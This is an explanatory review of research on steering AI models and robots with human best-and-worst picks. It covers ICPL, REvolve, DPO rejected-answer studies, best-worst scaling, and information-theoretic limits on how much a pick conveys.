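The volunteers made mistakes, but at least some did little harm because the chosen candidate was still good enough to build on. In one Humanoid run, the six robots of the first round had true scores of 0.6, 2.7, 4.5, 0.2, 2.5 and 5.9. The volunteer ruled out the two worst, which mostly spun around, and correctly saw that two others were slow. But the two fastest ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer chose the one that scored 4.5. In the fourth round, the volunteer again picked the second-best robot. Over the five rounds, the chosen robots scored 4.5, 6.1, 6.8, 6.4 and 7.0.

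Each run took two to three days because the volunteers had to wait several hours for new robots to train before every round. Someone revising a speech with a language model would not have this problem.

### The humanoid jump

In the most interesting trial, the task was to make a humanoid robot jump like a real human, and there was no score. The robots usually learned what Yu and colleagues call a "leg-lift jump", in which the robot raises one leg, pushes off with the other, then lowers the raised leg to stay in the air a little longer. This counts as a jump if the only criterion is leaving the ground, so a stand-in that measured height would probably have picked it. According to Yu and colleagues, loops that start from a leg-lift jump improve little and don't reach a human-like one.

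The volunteer passed over the leg-lift jump in the first round and picked a robot that never left the ground but seemed to be trying to jump with both legs. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off.

GPT-4o received code and training records but never saw the videos, so it could hardly have worked out that the volunteer cared about using both legs. Its reward functions kept the same four parts throughout, covering upward movement, sideways drift, the force on the legs and the position of the leg joints. Between rounds, the model mostly changed how sharply each part responded. So much of the progress probably came from the volunteer choosing among slightly different robots, and less from the model understanding those choices. A model that revises text is better placed to understand them, because it can read the same drafts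 as the person.

To test the result, Yu and colleagues showed 20 other volunteers two videos in random order, one of the ICPL robot and one of a robot trained without feedback. A volunteer had chosen the no-feedback robot from 180 candidates, so that method had many chances to produce a good jump. Seventeen of the 20 preferred the ICPL robot. If people had no preference, at least 17 of 20 would choose the ICPL robot in about one in 800 such tests.

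However, all 20 people judged the same pair of videos, so their votes show that one jump looked better than the other but don't measure how often ICPL produces a better jump. Yu and colleagues present the run as a successful one and give no success rate. They also acknowledge that they had few participants and that the results depend on how varied the first six reward functions are.

### Two other robot studies

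*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used many more human judgements. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions per round for seven rounds. In each round, ten people compared 20 pairs of videos each and could tick boxes to say what was good or needed improvement. A chess-style rating system turned the comparisons into a score for every function. GPT-4 then changed one part of a highly rated function or combined two of them. REvolve keeps a population of candidates from round to round, while ICPL carries forward a best and a worst.

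The researchers also ran an automatic version, in which a hand-written score replaced the comparisons and training statistics replaced the ticked boxes. New evaluators then compared the final robots:

| Task | REvolve with people | Automatic version |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1575 | 1529 |
| Humanoid running | 1586 | 1514 |
| Opening a door with a robotic hand | 1594 | 1524 |

Under the rating formula, these gaps mean the version with people would win 57% to 60% of comparisons. In driving, its rating came close to the 1586 of a human driver.

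More surprisingly, the version with people also did better on the hand-written score that the automatic version used to choose its candidates. In ICPL, by contrast, the stand-in chooser beat people on four of five tasks. The ticked boxes may explain the difference, since Hazra and colleagues point out that the automatic feedback on two of the tasks was sparse and the human feedback more detailed. They repeated each experiment only twice because of the cost of training, so the gap could also be partly luck.

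Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, needed far less feedback from each person. A user describes how a small four-legged robot should move, for example playfully or nervously. GPT-4 proposes four ways of walking, each defined by settings for speed, tilt and type of gait. The user ranks the four, and an algorithm finds the settings that best fit the ranking. There is only one round, and the ranking doesn't go back to GPT-4.

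Five people tried this with two behaviours each. They preferred its results to those of competing methods 77% of the time, with a margin of about 11 points. On a scale of 1 to 7, they gave it 5.5, compared with 3.9 for a robot based only on their description and 4.0 for one based on ranking random gaits. Letting people add written comments after they had seen the robot raised the description-only score to only 4.2. With ten behaviours in total, the study can detect only large differences.

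In a second experiment, 11 people rated finished robots, but the rankings had come from a known target instead of a person. The method scored 5.46, while a robot built from the description with no ranking scored 4.33. When GPT-4 ranked its own proposals, the score fell to 3.90. This supports the earlier finding that a model needs an outside signal to improve its work.

### Teaching assistants and student feedback

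The largest classroom trial involved text, but it used people's choices to change the model's weights. *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, by Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, describes the trial in two runs of a university probability course, each with about 300 students and more than ten teaching assistants. For every student answer, a teaching assistant saw two AI-written comments and could use one, edit one or write a new one. After each assignment, the researchers used these decisions for preference tuning and deployed the new model for the next assignment.

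In a blind test, ten current and former members of the course staff compared comments from the tuned model with comments from GPT-4o. They preferred the tuned model 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o 40.2%, and found neither suitable in the remaining 3%. This is a good result for a model with eight billion parameters, which was small even at the time. The staff liked that its comments were specific and encouraging, but sometimes found them wordy.

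However, the tuned model learned mostly from examples of good comments that the assistants wrote or edited, so the result should not be credited to their picks. Except for one assignment with technical problems, the assistants wrote between 49% and 71% of the comments. When an assistant used an AI comment unchanged, it added one pair to the training data, with the other AI comment as the rejected one. When an assistant wrote or edited a comment, it added two pairs, because the assistant's text counted as better than both suggestions. By this rule, roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of the training pairs contained an assistant's own words.

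The preference-tuned model had also started from a model trained on comments from earlier versions of the course. In the blind test, the staff rated that earlier model 2.82 out of 5 for insight, compared with 3.13 after preference tuning and 2.79 for GPT-4o. So the tuning helped, but this comparison can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of writing.

During the course itself, the assistants' choices were less consistent:

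| Assignment | Tuned model | GPT-4o | Assistant's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before preference tuning) | 12.5% | 16.3% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 21.1% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 14.8% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 13.8% | 58.7% |

The tuned model overtook GPT-4o, but it did not improve steadily from one assignment to the next. Woodrow and colleagues note that the questions changed every time and that a single assistant graded each question, so one assistant's taste could easily change the figures. The third assignment was also the first in a new run of the course.

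### Many studies of images, few of text

People can compare pictures at a glance, so images are a natural use for picks. In *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues had about 100 paid raters work through more than 7,000 five-round sessions. In each round, a rater saw 16 images in four columns, one for each version of the prompt, and picked the best column. Raters could add a comment of up to 12 words, but most didn't.

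The researchers trained an agent on these sessions to choose better prompts for the next round. New raters who compared the final images preferred the agent's to those of a Gemini model without this training, a relative improvement of 85% by the researchers' measure. Both systems received picks, so the result shows that a model can learn to use picks better, but it doesn't show whether picks are better than no feedback. Training only on simulated users gave slightly worse results than no training. Training on real sessions improved the results, and training on a mixture of the two worked best.

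In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) compared picking with writing more directly. Their system shows the user a question, such as what the main element of a hiking app's icon should be, with a labelled picture for each answer. The user clicks a picture, and the system adds that answer to the prompt. In a study with 128 people who chose their own tasks, users of the system rated the match between the image and what they had in mind 19.8% higher than those who rewrote prompts by hand, and they reported no extra workload.

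This system largely avoids the guessing problem in TPO. It tries to vary only one labelled feature between pictures, so the reason for a click is clear. However, the system has to identify which features to ask about. Neither image study asked people to mark a worst candidate.

No published user study appears to have had people repeatedly mark the best and worst of several text drafts while a model revised them. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people chose among chatbot replies, but no model used those choices to revise a reply. *T-POP* (2025) presents a similar method, which steers a model's text with pairwise comparisons collected during writing and doesn't change the model's weights. Its abstract mentions no human participants.

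Studies of people revising text with a model tend to use richer feedback than best-and-worst picks. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), people edited summaries, and a model inferred their preferences, such as sentence length and tone, from their edits. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) had experts improve summaries over several rounds with written comments, direct edits or both. The experts liked being able to fix phrases themselves, but one complained that when they didn't know how to fix the text, direct editing made it hard to benefit from the model's drafting skills. Best-and-worst picks might help such a user.

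## Does naming the worst candidate add anything to naming the best?

People have steered image generators by picking the pictures they preferred, and their picks were useful even though they never had to name the worst picture. Naming the worst takes extra effort, so it is worth asking for only if it adds something.

Naming the worst candidate may help because the contrast narrows down the possible reasons for the user's pick. If the user marks only the photocopier speech as best, it may have won because it is short, funny or tells a story. If the speech marked as worst is also short and funny, the story becomes the most likely reason. A rejected draft can also steer the model away from an approach it might otherwise take, such as listing job titles.

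When a user picks the best of five speeches, the model could already compare it with the other four. Naming the worst adds only which of those four the user liked least. The worst pick matters more in ICPL and TPO, because neither method shows the model any unmarked candidates. Without a worst pick, the model would have nothing to compare the best one with.

### Robots with and without a bad example

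Yu and colleagues tested the worst pick by removing parts of ICPL's prompt. In the two simplest versions, GPT-4 got no records of earlier winners and no summaries of how they differed. One version showed it the best and worst reward functions of the latest round, each with its training record. The other showed only the best. A stand-in chooser made the picks. Each figure is again the best of five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets:

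| Task | Best and worst shown | Only best shown |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.022 (0.14) | −0.014 (0.03) |
| Anymal | −0.009 (0.38) | −0.014 (0.42) |
| Ant | 10.53 (0.39) | 11.97 (0.71) |
| Humanoid | 9.42 (2.10) | 8.21 (2.88) |
| FrankaCabinet | 1.00 (0.18) | 0.51 (0.06) |
| ShadowHand | 11.63 (1.25) | 13.66 (1.83) |
| AllegroHand | 23.74 (8.80) | 25.39 (3.42) |

Scores were higher with the bad example on three tasks, lower on four, and again tied on the two balancing tasks. This split is about what we would see if the bad example made no difference, and most of the scores vary too much between runs for the result on any single task to be conclusive. Estimating the average run from the standard deviations doesn't change which condition scored higher on any task.

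The only large difference is on FrankaCabinet. Even there, the bad example may not explain the difference, because GPT-4 could reach 1.00 with no feedback. A run's score is its best function's score, and that includes the six functions GPT-4 writes before it gets any feedback. So in the five runs without a bad example, none of the 30 first-round functions can have scored above 0.51. Those runs started badly for reasons unrelated to the missing example, but they also failed to recover, and a bad example might have helped them do so.

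Yu and colleagues conclude from these tests that most of ICPL's components are useful. Yet the prompt with a single good example did about as well as the full ICPL prompt on Ant (11.97 versus 12.04) and slightly better on ShadowHand and AllegroHand. The full prompt did clearly better only on Humanoid and FrankaCabinet.

Leaving out the worst pick would save a person a good deal of work. Yu and colleagues count nine comparisons per round, five to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the rest. Over a full run, finding the worst takes 20 of the 49 comparisons.

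### Revising without a rejected draft

The evidence from TPO is more favourable to naming the worst candidate. Li and colleagues compared TPO with a "revision" baseline, in which the model repeatedly improves the best draft in the cache without seeing a rejected one. Both methods raised the reward model's scores in the first round, but from the second round on, TPO gained more. With models that were already preference-tuned, revision alone added little, while TPO still helped.

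However, the baseline removes both the rejected draft and the information that the remaining draft was chosen. Its prompt presents "a model response" and asks for strengths and weaknesses, so the model doesn't know that the draft beat others and may change what made it win.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the *worst* draft is especially useful or any second draft would do. A model might learn just as much from comparing the best draft with a random one of the others, and the user would then only have to pick the best. Nobody has run that test with TPO. TSAN often beat TPO without using a rejected draft, so a useful comparison evidently doesn't need a bad draft, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

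Li and colleagues report only reward-model scores for the revision baseline, and those scores come from the same kind of model that made the picks. They give no benchmark results for the baseline, so it is unclear how much of TPO's lead an independent judge would notice.

### Best-worst scaling in surveys

Survey researchers have long asked people for a best and a worst. Jordan Louviere developed this method, called best-worst scaling, in 1991, building on mathematical psychology from the 1960s. Respondents see a few items at a time, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. Four items form six pairs, and the two picks show which item the respondent prefers in five of them, compared with three if the respondent picks only the best. Each item appears in several sets, and its score is the percentage of times people picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

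*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) is the best-known test of the method. Paid workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one task they rated each term from −4 to 4, and in the other they picked the most positive and the most negative of four terms. Each task produced about 64,000 answers. The researchers then split each task's answers randomly in half, ranked the terms separately from each half and checked how well the two rankings agreed.

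The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many answers as ratings did to reach 0.95. The gap was much larger for difficult items. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. Part of the problem with ratings is that people are inconsistent. When the same worker rated a term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

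However, each answer in best-worst scaling takes more work, because the respondent must read four items and make two choices. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that the method takes about 4.5 times as long as putting items into categories. If that held for Kiritchenko and Mohammad's task, best-worst scaling would take about 35% more time even with 30% as many answers.

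The results also provide little evidence about the worst pick in particular, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with ratings and didn't test best picks alone. The high reliability they found comes from pooling thousands of answers, while a revision loop has two picks from one person.

A worst pick is clearly useful in Han and colleagues' own method, which orders a large set of product reviews from most negative to most positive. The method adapts quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm. A worker picks the best and worst of four reviews, and these two become fixed markers. Each later question shows the markers with two new reviews. A review that beats the best marker goes into a top group, one that falls below the worst marker goes into a bottom group, and anything else goes into a middle group. Repeating this inside each group gives nine groups, then 27.

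The resulting order agreed well with the reviews' star ratings, but the method was too expensive for large sets. Han and colleagues recommend a simple slider instead, whose rankings correlated at 0.88 with the star ratings.

In this kind of sorting, picking the worst item is as useful as picking the best, because every item has to be ranked. But someone revising a speech wants one good draft, so whether a poor draft comes fourth or fifth matters only if the model can learn something from it.

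### Do people pick the worst by the same standard?

Best-worst scaling scores a worst pick as the exact opposite of a best pick. This assumes that people use the same standard for both, which isn't always true, and many researchers make the assumption without testing it.

In one experiment, people with chronic pain chose between support programmes. Some picked only the best programme in each set and others only the worst. The worst picks were less consistent than the best picks, and the two groups seemed to care about different things. For example, the estimated value of personalised information was about twice as high when based on the best picks as when based on the worst. People who made both picks also answered less consistently and relied more on shortcuts.

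As feedback, the worst pick isn't inferior to the best pick in every respect. Campbell and Erdem (2015) found that when consumers chose the institutions they trusted most and least, an institution's position in the list had a particularly strong effect on which one they chose as most trusted.

If people do use two standards, a model that explains both picks with one reason will misread at least one of them. Suppose the user likes the photocopier speech for its story and rejects the job-title speech because it mentions an old demotion. A model comparing the two would probably conclude that the user prefers stories to lists. It would be right about the story but miss the objection to the demotion, so the next draft could mention it. In principle, a different standard makes the worst pick more valuable, because it carries information that the best pick lacks. The model can use this information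 only if it considers separately why one draft won and why the other lost.

### Rejected answers in preference tuning

Most of the evidence on how to choose a rejected example comes from preference tuning, where developers often build pairs from the best and worst of several answers. For example, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes generating four answers to each prompt, having a judge model score them from 1 to 10, and training on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The developers discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to prefer a certain length.

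Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested how much each half of a preference pair matters. They collected five answers to each prompt, from several models, and used a reward model to sort them into best, high, medium, low and worst. They tuned a small version of Llama on different pairings and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 12.7% before tuning.

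When the best answer was always chosen, the quality of the rejected answer made little difference. On the larger of two datasets, the win rate was 36.5 when the worst answer was rejected, 34.5 when a low-quality one was, 34.2 for medium quality and 33.6 for high. The quality of the chosen answer mattered much more. When the worst answer was always rejected, the win rate rose from 25.8 with a low-quality answer chosen to 36.5 with the best.

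Pan and colleagues also report a result by Khaki and colleagues (2024) that comes close to the test missing from TPO. Across several tasks, pairing the best answer with the worst gave about the same results as pairing it with one of the others chosen at random, so in that setting it was enough to know which answer was best.

Pan and colleagues also trained the same model without rejected answers, by having it imitate only the best ones. It scored 35.8, just below the 36.5 it reached with best-and-worst pairs. Across all five tests and both datasets, the pairs did better in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 5.1 points. Some of this lead may have other causes, because the two kinds of training differ in more than the rejected answers. Still, it is the best sign that picking the worst answer adds something, even if picking the best adds far more.

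There is also a theoretical case for concentrating on the best answer. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-N sampling gives the best possible trade-off between beating the original model and staying close to it. The researchers therefore train a model to write, in a single attempt, the kind of answer best-of-N sampling would select. This goal doesn't depend on which answer is worst, although rejected answers may still help a model reach it.

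### Why a terrible example may teach little

Using the worst answer becomes a problem when there are many to choose from. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst answers from increasingly large sets. The length-controlled win rate rose from 45.2% with five answers per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. More answers should have helped, since the best of 400 is better than the best of five.

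To find out what went wrong, the researchers chose answers by their distance from the average reward score. They tried 21 combinations of chosen and rejected answers on each of four models. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the chosen answer was always the best of 400:

| Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| The worst of 400 | 42.0 |
| Two standard deviations below average | 49.1 |
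| One standard deviation below average | 48.3 |
| Average | 48.2 |
| One standard deviation above average | 42.3 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 28.4 |

In this table, rejected answers anywhere from two standard deviations below average up to the average work almost equally well, although Xiao and colleagues call the lower end of that range crucial. The rejected answer's position mattered somewhat more when they chose a very good answer instead of the best one. Results are worse when the rejected answer is either the worst of hundreds or nearly as good as the chosen one.

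The formula for direct preference optimisation helps to explain this. Write *m* for the difference inside σ in the loss, which measures how far training has already moved the chosen answer ahead of the rejected one. The pair's influence on the weights is proportional to

$$\sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This is 0.5 at the start of training, when *m* is 0, and falls to 0.12 when *m* is 2 and 0.02 when *m* is 4. A good answer and a garbled one are easy to tell apart, so *m* grows quickly and the pair soon has almost no influence. Xiao and colleagues' training records fit this account. Of the six kinds of pair they tracked, best-and-worst pairs lowered the loss most, but models trained on them did worse on new questions than models trained on less extreme pairs. When both answers were very good, the loss hardly fell, presumably because the model couldn't tell them apart.

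Xiao and colleagues give a slightly different derivation. If reward scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the expected gap between the best and worst of *n* answers is roughly

$$2s\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

The gap in the reward model's scores keeps growing with *n*, and they argue that a large gap saturates the loss. But direct preference optimisation uses only which answer won, not the scores themselves, so a large gap can matter only indirectly, by making the two answers easier to tell apart.

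Pan and colleagues offer another explanation. If chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the model that minimises the loss is

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An answer becomes more likely if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Garbled text hardly ever appears among the chosen answers, so its ratio of chosen to rejected appearances is already close to zero, and adding more garbled examples to the rejected answers changes very little. A rejected example is more informative when it contains a fault that also appears in some good answers.

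Training on a rejected answer can even do harm. The loss depends only on how likely the two answers are relative to each other, so training can reduce it while making the chosen answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls more. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) proposes a bounded version of the loss that keeps the chosen answer's likelihood from falling too far and is less sensitive to the rejected answer.

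Researchers still disagree about how different the two answers should be. According to *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), some try to make the gap in quality as large as possible, while others prefer pairs with minimal differences. Pan and colleagues' results slightly favour using the worst answer, and Xiao and colleagues' results count against it. These findings are compatible because Pan and colleagues took the worst of five answers, while Xiao and colleagues had trouble with the worst of 60 or more.

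Xiao and colleagues' own remedy was to keep the best of all the answers but take the worst of only five. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of five averages about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well inside the range that worked. With this method, drawing more answers improved the tuned models, except that one got slightly worse between 100 and 200 answers.

A person who marks the worst of five drafts is therefore unlikely to pick an example that is too extreme. TPO, by contrast, takes its rejected draft from the whole cache, which held 120 drafts by the end of the largest run. Nobody has tested whether an extreme example is also less useful in a prompt, but there is reason to suspect so, because a very bad draft differs from the best one in almost every way and the pair doesn't show which difference mattered.

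## How much information does a pick carry?

Information theory sets an upper limit on how much a model can learn from a pick. Information is measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each bit halves the possibilities, so three bits single out one possibility among eight. In general, one of *n* equally likely answers carries log₂ *n* bits.

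### The ceiling for a set of candidates

With *K* candidates, there are *K* possible best picks. Each leaves *K* − 1 possible worst picks, which makes *K*(*K* − 1) combinations. A full ranking can come out in *K*! ways, where *K*! is the product of all the whole numbers up to *K*. The most that each kind of feedback can carry, in bits, is therefore:

$$\text{best: } \log_2 K \qquad \text{best and worst: } \log_2 K(K-1) \qquad \text{full ranking: } \log_2 K!$$

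| Candidates | Best | Best and worst | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 61.1 |

With two candidates, the worst pick adds no information because the best pick already determines it. With six, it adds 2.3 bits to the 2.6 from the best pick. But bits measure only how much a pick narrows the possibilities, not how useful that narrowing is. In preference tuning, the quality of the chosen response mattered far more than the quality of the rejected one, although the two picks carry nearly the same number of bits.

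The two picks also settle 2*K* − 3 of the pairwise comparisons in a set, because the best candidate beats the *K* − 1 others and the worst loses to another *K* − 2. With six candidates, that is nine of the 15 pairs, leaving open the six pairs among the middle four. Nine separate yes-or-no comparisons could carry nine bits, since they can come out in 512 ways. The two picks carry at most 4.9 bits, because they determine all nine results together and there are only 30 combinations of best and worst.

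### How 11 picks become 49 comparisons

This explains an oddity in the robot experiments with ICPL, where a full run counts as 49 comparisons although the person makes only 11 picks. Yu and colleagues count five comparisons for each best pick and four for each worst, plus four more for the final choice among the five round winners:

$$5 \times (5 + 4) + 4 = 49$$

The 11 picks are a best and a worst in each round and the final choice. Together they carry at most

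$$5 \log_2 30 + \log_2 5 \approx 27 \text{ bits.}$$

With 49 comparisons, the older methods could receive up to 49 bits, so ICPL did better with roughly half the information. It probably also required less viewing, since a person watches 30 videos in an ICPL run and rewatches five of them, while 49 comparisons of separate pairs involve 98 videos.

At most about 20 of the 27 bits can guide GPT-4. It writes no new reward functions after the fifth round, so only the picks from the first four rounds can influence its work. The worst pick in the fifth round has no effect, although it accounts for four of the 49 comparisons.

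A careful person also needs fewer than nine comparisons per round. They can split the six videos into three pairs, compare the videos in each pair, then find the best of the three winners and the worst of the three losers. This would take seven comparisons per round and 39 for a full run.

### Why real picks carry less

The ceilings assume that every answer is equally likely and that the chooser never makes a mistake.

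A pick carries little information on average when the model is already confident of the winner. Suppose the model is 90% sure that the user will prefer the photocopier speech to the list of job titles. If the user does, the pick carries only 0.15 bits. The opposite pick would carry 3.3 bits, but it happens only one time in ten, so the average is 0.47 bits.

Mistakes cost more than one might expect. If a person gets a two-way choice wrong with probability *e*, the pick carries

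$$1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e \log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits, where *H*(*e*) is the uncertainty that remains after the pick. An error rate of 10% leaves 0.53 bits, and one of 25% leaves 0.19.

Nobody can observe the error rate directly, but we can estimate it from how often two raters agree. Suppose they agree 73% of the time, a realistic figure for people comparing chatbot answers. If each is right with probability *p* and they err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

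$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

This gives *p* ≈ 0.84, so each rater is wrong about 16% of the time. A pick then carries about 0.36 bits, roughly a third of the maximum.

The calculation assumes that one of the two answers is better. If the raters have different tastes, their disagreement isn't error, and each pick may carry a full bit about the person who made it. For someone revising their own speech, a pick is wrong only if they would take it back on reflection. The calculation also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If both raters are biased toward long answers, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain, and the true figure is below 0.36 bits.

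Noise is hard to tell from taste in practice. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report on more than 100,000 human comparisons of chatbots, found that predictions of people's preferences stop improving at 66% accuracy and that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. If we treat each comparison as a two-way choice, a prediction that is right 66% of the time leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty is noise, which is useless to a model, and the rest is individual taste, which a user's picks should convey.

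Picks also become noisier as the candidates become more alike. Under the standard reward-model formula, if two drafts' scores differ by 2, a person picks the better one 88% of the time, and the pick carries up to 0.47 bits. If the scores differ by 0.5, those figures fall to 62% and 0.04 bits. TPO made the candidates more uniform in quality, so a person picking in its loop would probably read just as much in later rounds but give less information. The most informative pair is one where the user has a clear preference that the model can't predict.

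### What a pick leaves out

A pick leaves out the reason, and how hard that is to guess depends on which drafts the user sees. Suppose the user cares about only one of eight features of a speech, and the model has no idea which. Eight equally likely possibilities require three bits, so three error-free comparisons are enough if the drafts are right. The letters below show which draft in each pair has the feature:

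| Feature | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story | A | A | A |
| A joke | A | A | B |
| Short length | A | B | A |
| Formal tone | A | B | B |
| A list of jobs | B | A | A |
| A quotation | B | A | B |
| Thanks to the family | B | B | A |
| A closing toast | B | B | B |

A user who wants a quotation picks B, then A, then B, and no other feature produces that sequence. Each pick rules out half of the remaining features.

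Drafts not designed for this purpose are much less efficient. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each draft has each feature, and the user guesses when the two drafts don't differ in the feature they care about. Each pair then has a one-in-four chance of ruling out any given wrong feature, and ruling out all seven takes about 9.5 pairs on average.

Best-and-worst selection could in theory identify one feature out of eight in a single round. Four drafts allow 12 combinations of best and worst, so this works if every feature is strongest in one draft and weakest in another, and no two features share the same combination. The best pick alone has only four possible outcomes, which is too few to distinguish eight features.

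But the user could instead write "I'd like a quotation." That sentence gives the model as much information as three well-designed pairs, and the model doesn't need to have thought of the eight features in advance. A sentence can also carry more information than a pick. If a user is equally likely to make any of 1,000 remarks, the one they make carries about ten bits.

Some forms of feedback fall between the two. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation*, a 2025 paper on systems that recommend products or films, found it more effective to ask new users about the attributes of items as well as the items themselves. For speeches, this would mean asking whether the user likes quotations and which draft they prefer.

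Picks also leave out how strongly the user prefers one draft to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that a training method that uses only which answer won can't systematically select the model people would like most. Suppose model A is slightly better than model B on two tasks and disastrously worse on a third. A wins two of three comparisons, although most people would rather have B. The paper reports that including strength of preference in the training data produced models that people preferred. In a revision loop, a pick doesn't show whether the user loves the best draft or finds it the least bad of five.

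### Why a few bits can be enough

The user's picks only have to distinguish among likely wishes, because the model has already learned what retirement speeches are like and what people tend to want from them. Four or five bits per round would be far too few if the user had to specify a speech from scratch.

Prior knowledge reduces the number of picks needed in the eight-feature example. Suppose the model knows from experience that half of all users want a story, a quarter want a joke, an eighth want a short speech and a sixteenth want a formal tone, while the other four features share the last sixteenth equally. The uncertainty then falls from three bits to two. The first pair can compare the story with everything else, the second can compare the joke with what remains, and so on. This takes two picks on average instead of three.

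*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses this idea on a larger scale. Its system learns from the complete profiles of earlier users which preferences tend to go together. When a new user answers a question about one preference, it updates its guesses about the others. Its responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a competing method, and it needed three to five times fewer interactions.

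The robot experiments are a more extreme case. ICPL needed at most 27 bits from picks to beat methods that could receive up to 15,000 bits, largely because GPT-4 already encoded what running is.

Picks can help even when the model infers nothing from them, as long as the next round starts from the chosen draft. If draft quality follows a bell curve, the best of six drafts is on average about 1.3 standard deviations better than a typical draft.

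The model's prior knowledge is a disadvantage for a user with unusual wishes. Suppose someone wants the retirement speech to take the form of a mock job advertisement, and the model gives this idea a one-in-a-million chance. Singling it out takes about 20 bits, or at least five rounds of best-and-worst selection with five drafts, even if every pick carries the maximum information. In practice it would take far longer, because none of the early drafts would resemble a job advertisement. The user could convey the idea immediately with a short comment.

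### Reward-rational choice

Comparing a pick with a comment properly requires a model that covers both. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) develops such a model for robots. It treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and describes each kind by its options and a *grounding function* ψ that translates each option into behaviour.

| Feedback | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
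|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have shown | The behaviour itself |
| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Stopping there or carrying on |

The person is more likely to choose an option if the behaviour it stands for has a higher reward *r*, meaning that it suits them better:

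$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

The sum runs over all the options. The constant β measures how reliable the person is. When β is 0, they choose at random, and when it is large, they almost always choose the best option. With two options, this is the reward-model formula with the gap between the scores multiplied by β. The formula applies directly to a best pick, which is a choice among five drafts. Jeon and colleagues don't discuss worst picks, but one could treat a worst pick as a second choice among the remaining four drafts, with the sign of the reward reversed. That would again assume that people judge best and worst by the same standard.

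The robot starts with a range of possible rewards and gives more weight to those that make the person's choice likely. In the simplest case, where the person makes no mistakes and the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison cuts the space of possible rewards in two and rules out one side. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. When the person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, the robot learns to avoid the rug. It learns nothing about whether to reach the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration tells it more, because the person could have shown a path that missed the goal but chose one that reached it.

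Picks among drafts also carry no information about features that all the drafts share. If all five speeches end with a toast, no pick can reveal that the user hates toasts.

In this model, a comment such as an instruction is informative partly because of what the person could have said instead. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. The weakness of comments is that the robot has to guess these alternatives and may guess wrong. With a pick, it has the exact list of options the person saw and passed over.

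The expected value of any kind of feedback, in bits, is then

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r)}{P(c)}\right]$$

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability the robot gave to the choice beforehand, and *P*(*c* | *r*) is the probability it would have given if it had known the person's true reward. When a person never errs and all *K* options are equally likely to be the best, the formula gives log₂ *K*, the maximum for a best pick. Predictable or noisy choices carry less information. A robot could use the formula to decide which kind of feedback to ask for next, allowing for how much of the person's time each kind takes.

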